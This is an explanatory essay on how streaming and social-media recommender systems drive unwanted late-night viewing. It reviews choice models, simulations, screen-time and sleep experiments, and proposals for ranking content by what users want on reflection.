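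Session length is only part of the problem. At 10:30 the viewer is also choosing between particular options, one of which is bed. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give each option two scores. Enrichment is the value it has for the user, and temptation is the pull it exerts apart from that value. She picks the option with the highest total:

Choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

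λ is the weight she puts on enrichment, between 0 and 1. The table uses invented scores and a λ of 0.4.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | 8 | 1 | 3.8 |
| Next episode | 3 | 6 | 4.8 |
| Scrolling on her phone | 1 | 7 | 4.6 |
| Documentary | 6 | 2 | 3.6 |

If her only alternative to the episode is sleep, she watches the episode and gets an enrichment of 3. Without the offer she would have slept and got 8, so the offer lowers her enrichment by 5. She would choose sleep only if λ were above 0.5. If her λ is 0.6 at 8 pm, sleep scores 5.2 and the episode 4.2, so she plans an early night and then changes her mind when λ falls to 0.4. The rule can describe this reversal but doesn't explain why λ would fall.

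Anwar and colleagues point out that, under their rule, there is no limit to the harm an extra recommendation can do. In standard theory it can't do much harm, because a user who doesn't want it can ignore it. Under their rule, however, an option with an enrichment of −100 and a temptation of 74 would score 4.4, so the viewer would choose it over sleep. No television programme is that bad, but the same reasoning explains why it may be best to recommend nothing at 10:30.

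The same offer can also do her good. Suppose she would otherwise have lain in bed scrolling on her phone instead of sleeping. The episode then raises her enrichment from 1 to 3. The documentary would be better for her than either, but offering it would achieve nothing, because it scores lower than the phone, so she would keep scrolling.

One of the researchers had a similar experience with *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of nearly four hours. It was the first DVD they ordered from Netflix, and they sent it back unwatched four months later. They finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, when there was little else to do. So a recommender that tries to maximise enrichment, like the one Anwar and colleagues design, needs to estimate what the user would otherwise be doing.

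They say their rule suits YouTube and Netflix, where people choose what to watch, better than Instagram or X. In a social media feed, a user has seen most of a post before she can decide whether to look at it.

### When the system has data on a user's weaknesses

In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) simulated how a system would come to favour temptation, which the choice rule doesn't show. Their simulated recommenders differed in what they knew about their users. Each recommender chose one video a day from 1,000, and its only goal was for the user to watch that video to the end.

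Each video had five features related to people's preferences, such as genre and storyline, and five that exploited their irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. Each user had five matching preferences and five matching weaknesses. The probability that she would watch a video to the end was:

exp(−(R² + P²))

R is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and P is the distance between the video's tricks and her weaknesses. Her reward was 10 − 100R² for watching and zero for doing something else. The tricks affected whether she watched but not how much she got out of it.

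Suppose one video suits her preferences very well (R² = 0.03), but its tricks don't work on her (P² = 0.7). She finishes it 48% of the time, with a reward of 7. Another video suits her less well (R² = 0.13), but its tricks work better on her (P² = 0.13). She finishes it 77% of the time, with a reward of −3. A system that optimises for completed views will choose the second video.

The averages for 150 simulated users followed the same pattern. With a system that had full information about both their preferences and their irrationalities, users finished about 77% of the videos, and their average reward was about −2.4. With a system that always chose the video closest to their preferences, they finished only 46%, but their average reward was about +3.

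Three other systems also aimed for completed views but started with less information. The one that started with information about users' preferences did the least harm at first, then got worse as it learned users' weaknesses from viewing records. The one that started with information about their weaknesses did the most harm at first, then improved as it learned their preferences. The third started with neither and fell in between. As they learned, all three came to behave more like the system with full information.

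Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is more dangerous for an algorithm to know people's irrationalities than their preferences. In this simulation, the systems differ mostly in what they know at the start. Giving a system good information about preferences doesn't protect users for long if its goal is still to maximise completed views and it can learn the rest from their behaviour.

The negative reward also depends on how good the alternatives to watching are. Suppose the alternatives were much worse, so that the reward for watching was 50 − 100R². In the two-video example, the first video would give the user 0.48 × 47, or about 23, on average. The second would give her 0.77 × 37, or about 28, so the manipulative choice would be better for her because it got her to watch more often. The same thing happened when the viewer's alternative was scrolling on her phone.

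### Testing the assumptions

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the items in a session are independent, so the pull of one video doesn't depend on those before it. A drama series is an exception, since a cliffhanger in episode four makes episode five harder to resist.

Short videos may not be independent either. In *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026) applied an economic model of addiction to two sets of viewing records, one with about a million interactions from 10,000 volunteers. They found that watching made the next video more appealing at first and less appealing later, as people got tired of watching. The first phase lasted 6.7 minutes on average in one dataset and 4.9 minutes in the other. If this is right, p rises early in a session and then falls, and very long sessions should be rarer than a constant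 p implies.

However, Xu and colleagues estimated a video's appeal from clicks and from how much of it people watched. These measures can't distinguish videos people enjoyed from videos they merely couldn't stop watching. Also, people in the mood for videos may have watched more of both the earlier and the later ones, without the earlier ones affecting how much they watched later.

Kleinberg and colleagues tested one of their model's simplifications, that a user's interest ends suddenly at a random point. In an alternative version, each video is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. The formulas become more complicated, but users behave in much the same way.

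The assumption that users foresee their own behaviour matters more. The viewer doesn't need to know p or q, but she will quit when her utility reaches zero only if she has an accurate idea of how worthwhile a typical session is. If she wrongly believes she will always stop after the videos she wants, she expects a utility of 10 every evening and never quits. At a p of 0.95, she watches 24 videos on average and her utility is −9. If she expects to watch only half as many unwanted videos as she actually does, she keeps coming back until she is watching 20 of them a night, when her utility is −10.

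If viewers are as overconfident as many students in the sleep experiment were, the model underestimates how much harm they will put up with before they leave.

Foresight could also let a user train the algorithm. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, builds on the same division between an impulsive and a rational self. The rational self decides whether to start an item, and the impulsive self determines how long the user stays with it. One of his examples is someone who wants calm music while working but is easily distracted by a favourite singer.

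Suppose the singer's songs keep this person listening for 30 minutes and calm music keeps her listening for 10. A system that maximises listening time will prefer calm music only if she accepts the singer less than a third of the time. To get better recommendations later, she has to turn down songs she would have enjoyed. Other users who are happy to hear the singer make this harder, because the system starts out unsure which kind of user she is. Shirali shows that she will succeed only if she plans far enough ahead, and that this can mean planning a long way ahead. If she doesn't, the system steers her. A tired viewer at 10:30 seems unlikely to refuse an episode to improve next month's recommendations.

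The model also treats tastes as fixed, although Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that habit may play a major part in overconsumption. If a year of late nights raises the viewer's p from 0.8 to 0.9, her sessions grow from nine videos to fourteen without any change in what the platform offers, and a two-week experiment would miss most of that growth.

Her alternatives can also change. Suppose that after months of late nights she has dropped her evening class and seen less of her friends, so that W falls from 1 to 0.5. At a p of 0.9, her utility would rise from 1 to 8, even though the videos are no better and her life is worse, because the formula compares the service only with what else she has left to do. A platform could therefore appear more valuable to her partly because using it had left her with worse alternatives.

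Finally, the model counts only the forward-looking self's preferences. Anyone who doubts that the viewer has a true self would dispute this assumption, which affects the estimate of harm but not the predicted session length for someone who keeps visiting. The formula gives unwanted videos no value, even if the viewer enjoys them. If that enjoyment counted for 0.4 per video, each one would reduce her utility by 0.6 instead of 1, and at a p of 0.9 her total utility would be 4.6 instead of 1. If it counted for 1 or more, the extra nine videos would not reduce her utility.

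## How much viewing people do not want, and what it costs in sleep

Viewing records cannot show which episodes a person wanted to watch, so the simplest way to find out is to ask. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) surveyed 1,933 American smartphone users, of whom 42% thought they used their phones the right amount, 0.5% too little, and the rest too much. Those who thought they used them too much wanted to cut their use by 34% on average. The average participant wanted to spend 22% less time on Facebook, the same amount on email and maps, and slightly more on music and podcasts.

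Such answers take little effort to give. A person may say she wants to spend a third less time on her phone and read more poetry without doing either.

Another possible measure is regret, which *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* defines as the value of the best option a person had minus the value of the one the system recommended. By this definition, a viewer who stays up late can have high regret without feeling any, if she never thinks about the sleep she missed. Nobody can observe the evening she would have had without the recommendation, so the paper uses simulated people. With real people, researchers can randomly give some viewers help with stopping and compare them with the rest.

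### Payments and self-set limits

In spring 2020, Allcott and colleagues recruited adults aged 18 to 64 for an experiment through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that did not mention phone use. Participants installed an Android app that logged what was on the screen every five seconds. The experiment focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which together took up 153 of the participants' 333 minutes of phone time a day. The researchers count all six as social media, although people also use browsers for other things.

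For three weeks, a randomly chosen quarter of the participants could earn $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use of the six apps, up to $150. This works out at $2.50 for each hour they gave up. They used the apps for 56 minutes a day less than the control group, a 39% reduction, so much of this time was worth less than $2.50 an hour to them. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps less, by 19 minutes a day for the first three weeks and 12 minutes for the next three, which Allcott and colleagues interpret as habit.

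Participants had predicted that the effect would last, but they did little with that knowledge. They heard about the payments three weeks in advance and could have made the paid weeks easier by using that time to weaken the habit. Their use fell by only about 5 minutes a day over those three weeks, mostly soon after the announcement. People seem to ignore their habits when they pick up the phone, even though they understand them when answering a survey.

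The other treatment tested self-control more directly. It let a random 60% of participants, chosen independently of the payments, set a daily time limit for each app, which took effect the next day. When the time ran out, the app closed. Some participants could reopen it at once, but most had to wait between 2 and 20 minutes or could not extend the limit at all. Although nobody paid them to use the feature, 89% at some point set limits tighter than their earlier use, and 78% still had such limits in the final weeks. Over 12 weeks, the feature cut use of the six apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, participants turned down $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

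Much of the saved time went to other screens. Participants with limits spent about 12 more minutes a day on other phone apps, and estimated that they used the six services on other devices for about 4 more minutes a day. If both figures are right, their total screen time fell by only about 6 minutes a day. The payments did not cause a similar shift. A viewer whose television locks at 10:30 might likewise pick up her phone, and the lock would then do little for her sleep.

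### From 22 minutes to 31% of use

Allcott and colleagues conclude that self-control problems cause 31% of the use of these apps, almost twice the 16% that the limits removed. The larger figure comes from a model that combines the results of the limits and the payments:

1. In the first three weeks, the limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day. The model assumes that they removed temptation completely, so it treats this as temptation's immediate effect.
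2. The lasting effects of the payments show how strong the habit is and how fast it fades. An extra minute a day in one three-week period adds about 0.34 minutes a day in the next, 0.10 in the one after, and so on, for about 0.49 minutes in all.
3. If removing temptation lowers use by x minutes a day in the long run, weaker habits account for 0.49x of that. So x = 24.3 + 0.49x, which makes x about 48.
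4. The participants started from 153 minutes a day, and 48 is 31% of 153.

The third step is the least certain. If weaker habits kept adding to the effect of the limits, the reduction should have grown over the 12 weeks, but it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes a day in the last week. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that people lost some of their motivation or that habits respond differently to limits than to payments. The experiment measured the 16%, but the 31% is a projection that the results from later weeks do not support.

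Other choices make the estimate more conservative. People kept extending their limits, so the limits cannot have removed all temptation. If nobody had extended them, the limits would have cut use by about 53 minutes a day. Most alternative versions of the model gave larger effects, as did weighting the sample to resemble US adults. However, weighting cannot correct for every difference, and only 0.8% of people who saw the advertisements clicked on them. The surveys also guided participants through setting limits that matched their ideals, and Allcott and colleagues expect that offering the feature without this guidance would have had a smaller effect.

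Individuals differ widely from the average. According to the model, self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of viewing a day for about a quarter of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. People in the first group would gain almost nothing from a limit.

None of this concerns television streaming. The experiment gives no basis for applying its 31% figure to the bedtime viewer's two hours, which would give 37 minutes. She watches long episodes on a television, while the participants used phones in the first months of a pandemic, and YouTube was the only video service among the six apps.

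### What the unwanted time is worth

In June 2026 the three economists published *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment. They warn that the dramatic growth of short-video feeds since 2020 may have changed both the kind and the amount of unwanted use. They also update an estimate of what that use costs.

Payments of $2.50 an hour reduced use by 56 minutes a day, so a charge of about $1.09 an hour should reduce it by 24.3 minutes, as much as the limits did. The user's loss on those minutes ranges from almost nothing, for those that were only just unwanted, to the full $1.09 an hour for the least worthwhile. The average loss is half of $1.09 an hour, which over 24.3 minutes comes to about 22 cents a day. Across 254 million American users, that is $20.3 billion a year.

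The estimated cost of 22 cents a day is small for a problem that people describe as addiction. Allcott and colleagues say that overuse does not mean social media harms its users overall, and cite estimates that individual platforms provide Americans with benefits worth between $50 billion and over $300 billion a year. However, the 22 cents includes lost sleep only to the extent that participants considered it when they set their limits. If they underestimated how badly a short night would affect the next day, the true cost is higher. The calculation also leaves out any benefit or harm that builds up over months.

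The payments slightly improved self-reported well-being, raising an index of it by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better and felt less distracted. The limits raised it by 0.04, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither treatment had a significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. On a broader index that included signs of addiction, the effects were two to three times as large for people who had said beforehand that they wanted to cut down. This is some evidence that people who ask for help with their screen time benefit more from it.

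The brief also proposes distinguishing addictive features from merely engaging ones by whether people choosing in advance would want them. A viewer might set aside more time tomorrow for a better-written series, whereas a five-second countdown might make her want to lock the television. Both increase her viewing, so a company would need to ask about her plans or offer her a lock to tell them apart.

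Some unwanted use would not show up even then. The brief cites research by Bursztyn and colleagues on people who stay on a platform because everyone else is there, though they would prefer that it did not exist. These people have no self-control problem and would not set a limit, because they would miss out if only they left. A fan who stays up to watch a finale before anyone can spoil it is in a mild version of the same position.

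### Evidence that personalisation helps

If self-control problems account for a third of use, people presumably want most of the rest, and recommendations may help them find it. *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* (Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov, 2024) studied a randomised experiment at a large online retailer, which showed some customers a personalised ranking of products and others a standard list of bestsellers. Customers who saw the personalised ranking searched and bought more.

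More purchases do not prove that customers were better off, so Donnelly and colleagues estimated a model of how people search and what products are worth to them. The model implied that personalisation substantially raised consumer surplus, the difference between what goods are worth to buyers and what they pay, even though the retailer gave some weight to its own profit. The gains were uneven, according to *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*.

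The welfare result in *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* relies on inferring what people value from what they choose. That inference is easier to defend in shopping. Someone buying a kettle has to pay for it, can compare it with others and can wait until tomorrow to decide, so her choice is likely to reflect what she wants. The bedtime viewer is in a similar position at seven in the evening, when she is looking for a new series and a good ranking saves her half an hour of browsing, but not at 10:30, when she is no longer looking for anything.

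### How many people are addicted?

The 31% is a share of use and does not measure how many users are addicted. Estimates of that number usually come from questionnaires. *A cross-sectional study on social media addiction* classified 18.3% of 720 students in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh as addicted because they scored at least 24 on the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale. *The impact of social media use on college students' mental health*, a review, cites a rate of 8.64% among medical students in Punjab.

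The two groups of students may really differ, but addiction rates also depend on the threshold researchers choose. In Madhya Pradesh the average score was 19.4, with a standard deviation of 5.6. If scores followed a bell curve, raising the threshold from 24 to 27 would reduce the share of students classed as addicted from about 21% to about 9%.

A more basic dispute is whether the scores measure a disorder at all. The main questionnaires take their criteria from substance addiction and add the answers into a single score. *Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior* (2026) questions this approach using an international survey of schoolchildren. A teenager could score highly on some criteria, such as how often he thinks about social media, because he is enthusiastic about it. In the survey by Allcott and colleagues, 84% of participants often or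 always had at least one sign of moderate addiction. The most common sign was checking the phone immediately on waking, which over 70% did, but many of them probably also used the phone as an alarm clock.

People also seem to cope well when they cut down. Nautilus describes a study in which students used social media much less without severe effects on their mood or cravings. Their total screen time did not fall much, as with the limits, because they spent a lot more time on video games and online shopping. Wadsley, one of the researchers, thinks heavy use may be better described as a habit than an addiction, though a habit can still become harmful. Anderson and Wood's Instagram survey also supported this view.

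Scientific American attributes the field's conflicting results partly to researchers' reliance on self-reports, which are subjective and not always accurate. It also mentions a study of more than 100,000 Australian students in which older adolescents who used social media moderately after school reported greater well-being than those who did not use it at all.

For the bedtime viewer, little depends on settling these disputes, since habit and self-control problems both come in degrees.

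### How young adults explain their own clicks

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, asked 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 why they engage with posts they do not want. In a survey beforehand, participants had one minute to scroll through eight Facebook posts and respond as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts according to what they would like in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable news sources than to unreliable ones, but did not engage significantly more with the reliable ones.

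Participants mostly blamed the platforms. They said controversy attracts reactions, reactions make money, and algorithms amplify the most opinionated users because they react the most. One participant liked a single conspiracy post and was then shown many more. The people most satisfied with their feeds tended to feel in control of them.

These explanations may well be right about social media, but they cannot explain the gap in the survey, because participants saw a fixed set of posts that no algorithm had chosen for them and still engaged with material they would not have picked. YouTube users in the study by Lukoff and colleagues were also quicker to blame the app than themselves for their lapses.

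The study does not show how common the gap is either. Kim and colleagues wanted to interview people who had a gap, so they excluded the four survey participants without one. Their definition was also easy to meet. A participant had a gap if she engaged with a low-quality post after giving that kind of post at most one coin, which is only slightly less than the 1.25 coins each post would get if she split ten coins equally among eight posts.

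In the interviews, participants arranged a news feed for an imaginary person, such as an undecided 18-year-old. Kim and colleagues chose this set-up so that participants would feel less pressure to make themselves look good, but what people think an 18-year-old ought to read may differ from what they want to read themselves after a long day. Most participants put trustworthy and balanced sources first. Four produced something like an engagement-driven feed. Two of them did so deliberately, one reasoning that a company wants people to stay on its site as long as possible. The other two wanted a trustworthy feed but did not know which sources to trust, so better information would have helped them.

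### Sleep in surveys and diaries

Unwanted screen time can take the place of work or a walk rather than sleep. The weakest evidence on how much sleep people lose comes from cross-sectional surveys, which compare people who were each questioned once.

*Sleepless in Germany* reports a survey of 548 adults who rated their bedtime procrastination from 1 to 5. Each additional point was associated with going to bed about 62 minutes later, getting up about 41 minutes later, and sleeping about 22 minutes less a night. People made up for roughly two-thirds of the delay by getting up later, but many of them were students, who can often sleep in. A viewer who has to get up at 6:30 would lose nearly the whole hour.

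Procrastination scores explained only 8% of the differences in sleep, and the scale does not measure whether a series, a book or the washing-up kept people from going to bed. The reported bedtimes also had a standard deviation of almost three hours, which suggests that some people entered theirs wrongly. When 96 participants answered again six weeks later, those with higher initial scores still went to bed later. They did not report significantly worse sleep, but a weak link would be hard to detect among so few people.

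*Digital Devices Use and Sleep in Adolescents* (Fiore, Arena and colleagues, 2025) brings together seven systematic reviews, which cover 109 different studies, most of them cross-sectional. The table gives the correlations from one of these reviews, by Bartel and colleagues. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Activity | Correlation with hours of sleep | Correlation with a later bedtime |
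|---|---|---|
| Computer use | −0.16 | 0.15 |
| Smartphone use | −0.10 | 0.13 |
| Internet use | −0.09 | 0.21 |
| Video games | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Television | −0.06 | Not significant |

These relationships are weak. A correlation of −0.06 means differences in television viewing account for less than 0.5% of the differences in how long teenagers sleep. Even in the strongest relationship, internet use accounts for less than 5% of the differences in bedtime. Another of the reviews found a correlation of −0.33 between smartphone use and a broader measure of healthy sleep, but it came from only three studies whose results varied widely. The same review found a correlation of −0.06 for total screen time.

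The reviews' findings also differ. One found moderate evidence that teenagers who play video games sleep less, while Bartel and colleagues found no meaningful relationship. All seven reviews linked device use to later bedtimes, though not for every device.

Small correlations could hide large sleep losses for a few teenagers, but they could also exist if screens had no effect on sleep. For example, an insomniac watches television at 1 a.m. because she is already awake. A teenager whose body clock runs late has an extra hour every evening, and will probably spend some of it on his phone.

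Sleep diaries deal with part of this problem because researchers can compare a person's late nights with her own early ones, which rules out fixed differences between people, such as being a night owl. *Sleepless in Germany* reports that German university students, tracked with diaries and wearable devices, were more likely to put off going to bed on stressful days, and that this delay went with poorer sleep and less alertness the next day. But a stressful day might both keep a student up and spoil her sleep, in which case going to bed on time would help only a little.

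### Bedtimes in the streaming years

*The role of shifted television viewing on earlier bedtimes* (Meyer, Saint Onge and Siengsukon, 2025) found that US adults' bedtimes became earlier as streaming spread. If streaming kept people up, one would expect the opposite. The data cover 196,569 adults from a national survey run every year from 2003 to 2019. Interviewers took each person through a single day, activity by activity, up to 4 a.m. on the day of the interview. This helps because people find it easier to remember last night's bedtime than to work out their usual one.

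Between 2009 and 2017, the share of American households that paid for a streaming service rose from 10% to 55%. Yet from 2003 to 2019, the average bedtime moved about 15 minutes earlier. The table shows the change in bedtime by age group and the share of each group that mainly watched television by streaming in 2017.

| Age | Change in weekday bedtime | Change in weekend bedtime | Mainly streamed in 2017 |
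|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 21 minutes earlier | 33 minutes earlier | Over half |
| 30–49 | 15 minutes earlier | 16 minutes earlier | 37% |
| 50–64 | 20 minutes earlier | 7 minutes earlier (not significant) | 10% |
| 65 and over | No move to earlier bedtimes | No move to earlier bedtimes | 5% |

People under 65 also stopped watching television earlier in the evening. On weekdays, about 42% of them watched at some point between 10 and 11 p.m. in 2003, and 33% did in 2019. Viewing between 7 and 9 p.m. increased. In a statistical analysis, the earlier end to viewing accounted for nearly 45% of the change in weekday bedtimes and 49% of the change at weekends.

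Meyer and colleagues suggest that streaming lets people fit television around their sleep. In 2003, viewers who wanted to see a drama that started at ten usually had to stay up until eleven. By 2019, viewers, including those who watch at bedtime, could start it at eight or save it for Saturday.

This is good evidence against the idea that streaming made American adults in general go to bed later. It is weaker evidence that streaming made them go to bed earlier. The survey does not distinguish streaming from other television, and the differences between age groups only partly fit the explanation. Few people aged 50 to 64 mainly streamed, yet their weekday bedtimes changed about as much as those of the youngest adults. Growing public awareness of the importance of sleep might explain that better. The analysis of viewing times also does not show which decision came first, since someone who has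 decided to be asleep by ten will turn off the television earlier for that reason.

Phones might account for some of the change. A person who gets into bed at ten and watches videos until eleven may tell the interviewer that she went to sleep at ten. As more people took phones to bed, this mistake would have made them appear to fall asleep earlier than they did. The data also stop in 2019, before much of the growth in short video.

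Even if streaming moved the average bedtime earlier, some viewers could still be losing two hours of sleep. Meyer and colleagues compared years with more and less streaming, but the relevant comparison for someone watching at 10:30 p.m. is between different designs of a streaming service. A service could let people watch whenever they like without automatically starting the next episode.

### Experiments on screens and sleep

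Random assignment removes most doubts about causation. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, both the payments and the limits reduced how often people said they had lost sleep by using their phones late at night. The payments also improved a combined measure of concentration, distraction and sleep quality, though the limits did not. This suggests that some phone use makes people lose sleep, at least among those who volunteer for such a study. But participants answered on a scale from "never" to "always", so their answers cannot be converted into minutes of lost sleep. They also knew they were supposed to be cutting down, and may have wanted to report success.

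Avery and colleagues paid students to sleep, and evening screen time fell among those who complied. Taking away their screens would not necessarily make them sleep, since they might stay up talking instead.

None of these sleep studies separates the effect of the algorithm from that of screen use. Limits and payments reduced the use of whole apps, including messages from friends and anything people looked up for themselves. Netflix's comparison of older and newer recommendation systems isolated the effect of ranking, and the autoplay experiment isolated the effect of the countdown, but neither measured sleep. Even if people had slept for all the time they saved by turning autoplay off, the experiment would not show how much the choice of programme matters.

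A streaming company could test whether ranking titles by predicted viewing time reduces sleep. It would give two random groups the same catalogue and the same screen, but use this ranking after 10 p.m. for only one group. Volunteers in both groups would wear sleep trackers. The test would have to be large, since two months of improvements to Netflix's recommendations barely changed how long people watched.

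## Ranking by what users want on reflection

If viewing time is a poor guide to what the bedtime viewer wants, a service can add a better one to its formula. In the invented example from 11:30 pm, a calm talk scored 2.23 and a drama with a cliffhanger scored 6.21. Suppose the service asks some users the next morning whether they are glad they watched, and trains a model to predict their answers. If the model gives the talk a 70% chance of a "yes" and the drama 20%, the talk ranks higher once the new term's weight reaches about 8. At a weight of 2, the drama still scores higher, 6.61 to 3.63.

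So it matters what the company asks, how well it can predict the answers, and how much weight it gives them. People in the industry call such measures non-engagement signals. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) summarises a one-day workshop of 18 people, with seven major platforms represented. It describes much unrealised potential in these signals, but also obstacles such as scarce or poor data and complicated trade-offs.

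### Surveys in the formula

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that now affects the ranking of short videos on Facebook. In randomly chosen sessions, Meta asks users a single question, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", which they answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta reduces the answers to two categories and trains a small model to predict them for videos nobody has been asked about. It then gives a modest boost to videos with a high predicted match and demotes those with a low one.

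When Meta's earlier rules of thumb identified a video as matching a user's interests, they were correct 48.3% of the time. The new model raised this precision to 63.2%. In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

A company can evidently ask users for their views without losing engagement. But this question is about whether a video matches the user's interests, and the bedtime viewer would give her series top marks at 11:30. Adding a term for matching interests to the ranking would therefore push the series further up her list. To help her, the company would have to ask whether she was glad she had watched it that night.

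Meta has few survey answers to learn from, so it uses the main system's predictions about behaviour as inputs to the survey model. This lets a few thousand answers a day influence the ranking of every video, but it limits what the model can learn. If a regretted episode and a welcome one produce the same viewing record, the model needs another input, such as the time of day, to tell them apart.

People who answer a survey may also differ from those who skip it. Meta weights the responses to correct for this, but weighting works only for differences the company has recorded. A viewer who is already late for bed may be especially likely to skip the survey.

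### The survey test

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a platform could use a small number of answers to check whether engagement is a safe guide to what users want, rather than to rank content. It would ask people after a session how satisfied they were and compare their answers with how long they stayed.

The table applies their model to the earlier viewer. A video she still wants is worth v = 3, and the same time spent elsewhere is worth W = 1. The chance that she still wants more after each video is q = 0.8, and moreishness is p = 0.9.

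| Videos in the session | Average utility of sessions that long |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 3.3 |
| 9 | 3.7 |
| 14 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 0.7 |
| 30 | −5.7 |

Satisfaction rises at first because a longer session usually means she found more videos she wanted. It falls later because, with these numbers, the average number of wanted videos never exceeds nine, however long the session lasts. A platform that sees this pattern probably has content that is valuable but also moreish, and Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that it might help users to limit their time.

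The pattern appears only when p is greater than q and v is more than twice W. If p is greater than q but v is less than twice W, satisfaction falls from the start. If q is greater than p, satisfaction rises with session length, at least among long sessions.

A platform can pass this test and still do a lot of harm. If p is 0.8 instead of 0.9, satisfaction rises by half a point with every extra video, even though four of the nine videos in an average session are unwanted.

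The platform could catch this with a more direct question, asking people how much they had wanted to watch and comparing their answers with how much they did watch. If the answers average five videos and the records average nine, the four extra videos equal p/(1 − p), so p is 0.8. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimising this "regretful use", because it is also zero for a user who never opens the app.

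Both tests depend on when the platform asks. At half past midnight the viewer has enjoyed two episodes but hasn't yet felt the tiredness that follows, so her answer will leave out most of the downside. The platform should also compare similar evenings. Long sessions may get good ratings because people have them on Fridays, when they can sleep in.

### Return visits

In the Kleinberg model, the forward-looking self decides whether to open the service, so returning to it is better evidence that a user values it than staying on it longer. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) mentions a recommender built on this idea by Agarwal and others, which uses the timing of people's returns to judge whether recommendations fit their reflective preferences. Morewedge and colleagues similarly propose observing behaviour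 over a longer period, to move algorithms from "wants" towards "shoulds". They also suggest training algorithms on people who already make better decisions or are in a desired state, such as happier users.

It takes time to see whether users return, so researchers at Meta tried asking them in advance. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) collected 63,708 responses by asking users in 18 countries who had just been shown a video how likely they were to come back for more like it. Adding the answers to a model that predicted who would return the next day raised its accuracy from 78% to 83%.

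The researchers then trained a second model to predict the answer for any user and video, and added it to the final ranking stage on a large platform. A video gets a boost if the predicted chance of a positive answer is above 76%, and a penalty if it is below 38%. Anything in between keeps its place. Over a 14-day experiment, "not interested" responses fell by 2.6 and reports of content by 1.36, while sessions per user rose by 0.030. The paper labels these changes as percentages in one place and as percentage points in another, but the rise in sessions is tiny on either reading.

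A return visit can also come from habit. The bedtime viewer has come back every night this month, and if asked, she would truthfully say she was very likely to do so again. Bakhshi and colleagues also tested the question "Was this video worth your time?" and found that the answers did not improve predictions of who returned the next day, although answers to the two questions had a correlation of 0.63. If knowing that a video was worth someone's time does not help predict her return, a system that optimises for returns gains little by taking it into account.

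### Controls and plain-language instructions

Users can also tell a system directly what they want. Facebook has "Show More" and "Show Less" buttons, and Meta has described building a model to generalise from people's use of them. Meta mentions people who like a post and then ask to see fewer posts of that kind. A system trained only on likes would have shown them more.

Researchers have tested more elaborate controls. According to Kim and colleagues, one project let users of the film site MovieLens choose between recommendation algorithms, another offered sliders for news topics, and a third let people filter several social media feeds for qualities such as rudeness. But Kim and colleagues also cite evidence that users often struggle with such controls and have a limited understanding of how their actions shape a feed. Étienne Brown argues in *Recommended Selves* that controls should come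 with explanations, because someone who doesn't know why an item appeared may draw the wrong conclusion about the system or about herself.

None of these controls fits the viewer's problem very well. If she presses "Show Less" on her series, she may lose it at 7:00 as well as at 10:30. She would have to say something like "on weeknights, don't offer me anything that ends after 10:30, unless it's the last episode."

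A language model could read a user's written request and estimate how well each title fits it. The service could then add the estimate to its formula or remove the titles that fail. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) proposes controlling recommender systems in natural language and reports a user study. This approach avoids what Kim and colleagues consider a basic limitation of surveys, that they ask about items one at a time.

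Ranking by users' instructions also has weaknesses. People leave things out, so a viewer who asks for "more serious films" could mean documentaries or tragedies. Her instruction can go out of date, as when her working hours change. And if she can cancel it with another sentence, she can type "just this once" when she is tired at 10:30.

### Taking account of what she would do instead

All of these methods estimate how good an item is. Anwar and colleagues designed a recommender that also accounts for what the user will do if she rejects an item. It aims to maximise the enrichment of what she consumes, including off the platform, so a worthy recommendation that she ignores contributes nothing.

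In the earlier example, offering the next episode (enrichment 3) harmed the viewer if she would otherwise have slept (enrichment 8), but helped her if she would otherwise have scrolled on her phone (enrichment 1). Usually the service won't know which she would do. Let s be the chance that her alternative is sleep. With the offer she gets 3 either way, and without it she gets an average of:

8s + 1 × (1 − s) = 1 + 7s

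This is more than 3 when s is greater than 2/7, or about 29%. So if she would go to bed on even one night in three, the service should leave the episode out.

The threshold changes if the service has a better programme. Suppose it can offer a short comedy with an enrichment of 5 and a temptation of 5, which gives it a choice score of 5.0, higher than any of her other options. Offering the comedy is worth 5, and offering nothing is better only if s is above 4/7. But any programme that draws her away from the phone will also keep her from going to bed, because it must score more than 4.6 to beat the phone, and sleep scores only 3.8.

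Hiding episode five is also not enough if her home screen shows another gripping drama. In this model, a set of recommendations has the same effect as showing only the item with the highest choice score. The documentary, with a score of 3.6, could stay on the screen because she would choose either alternative over it.

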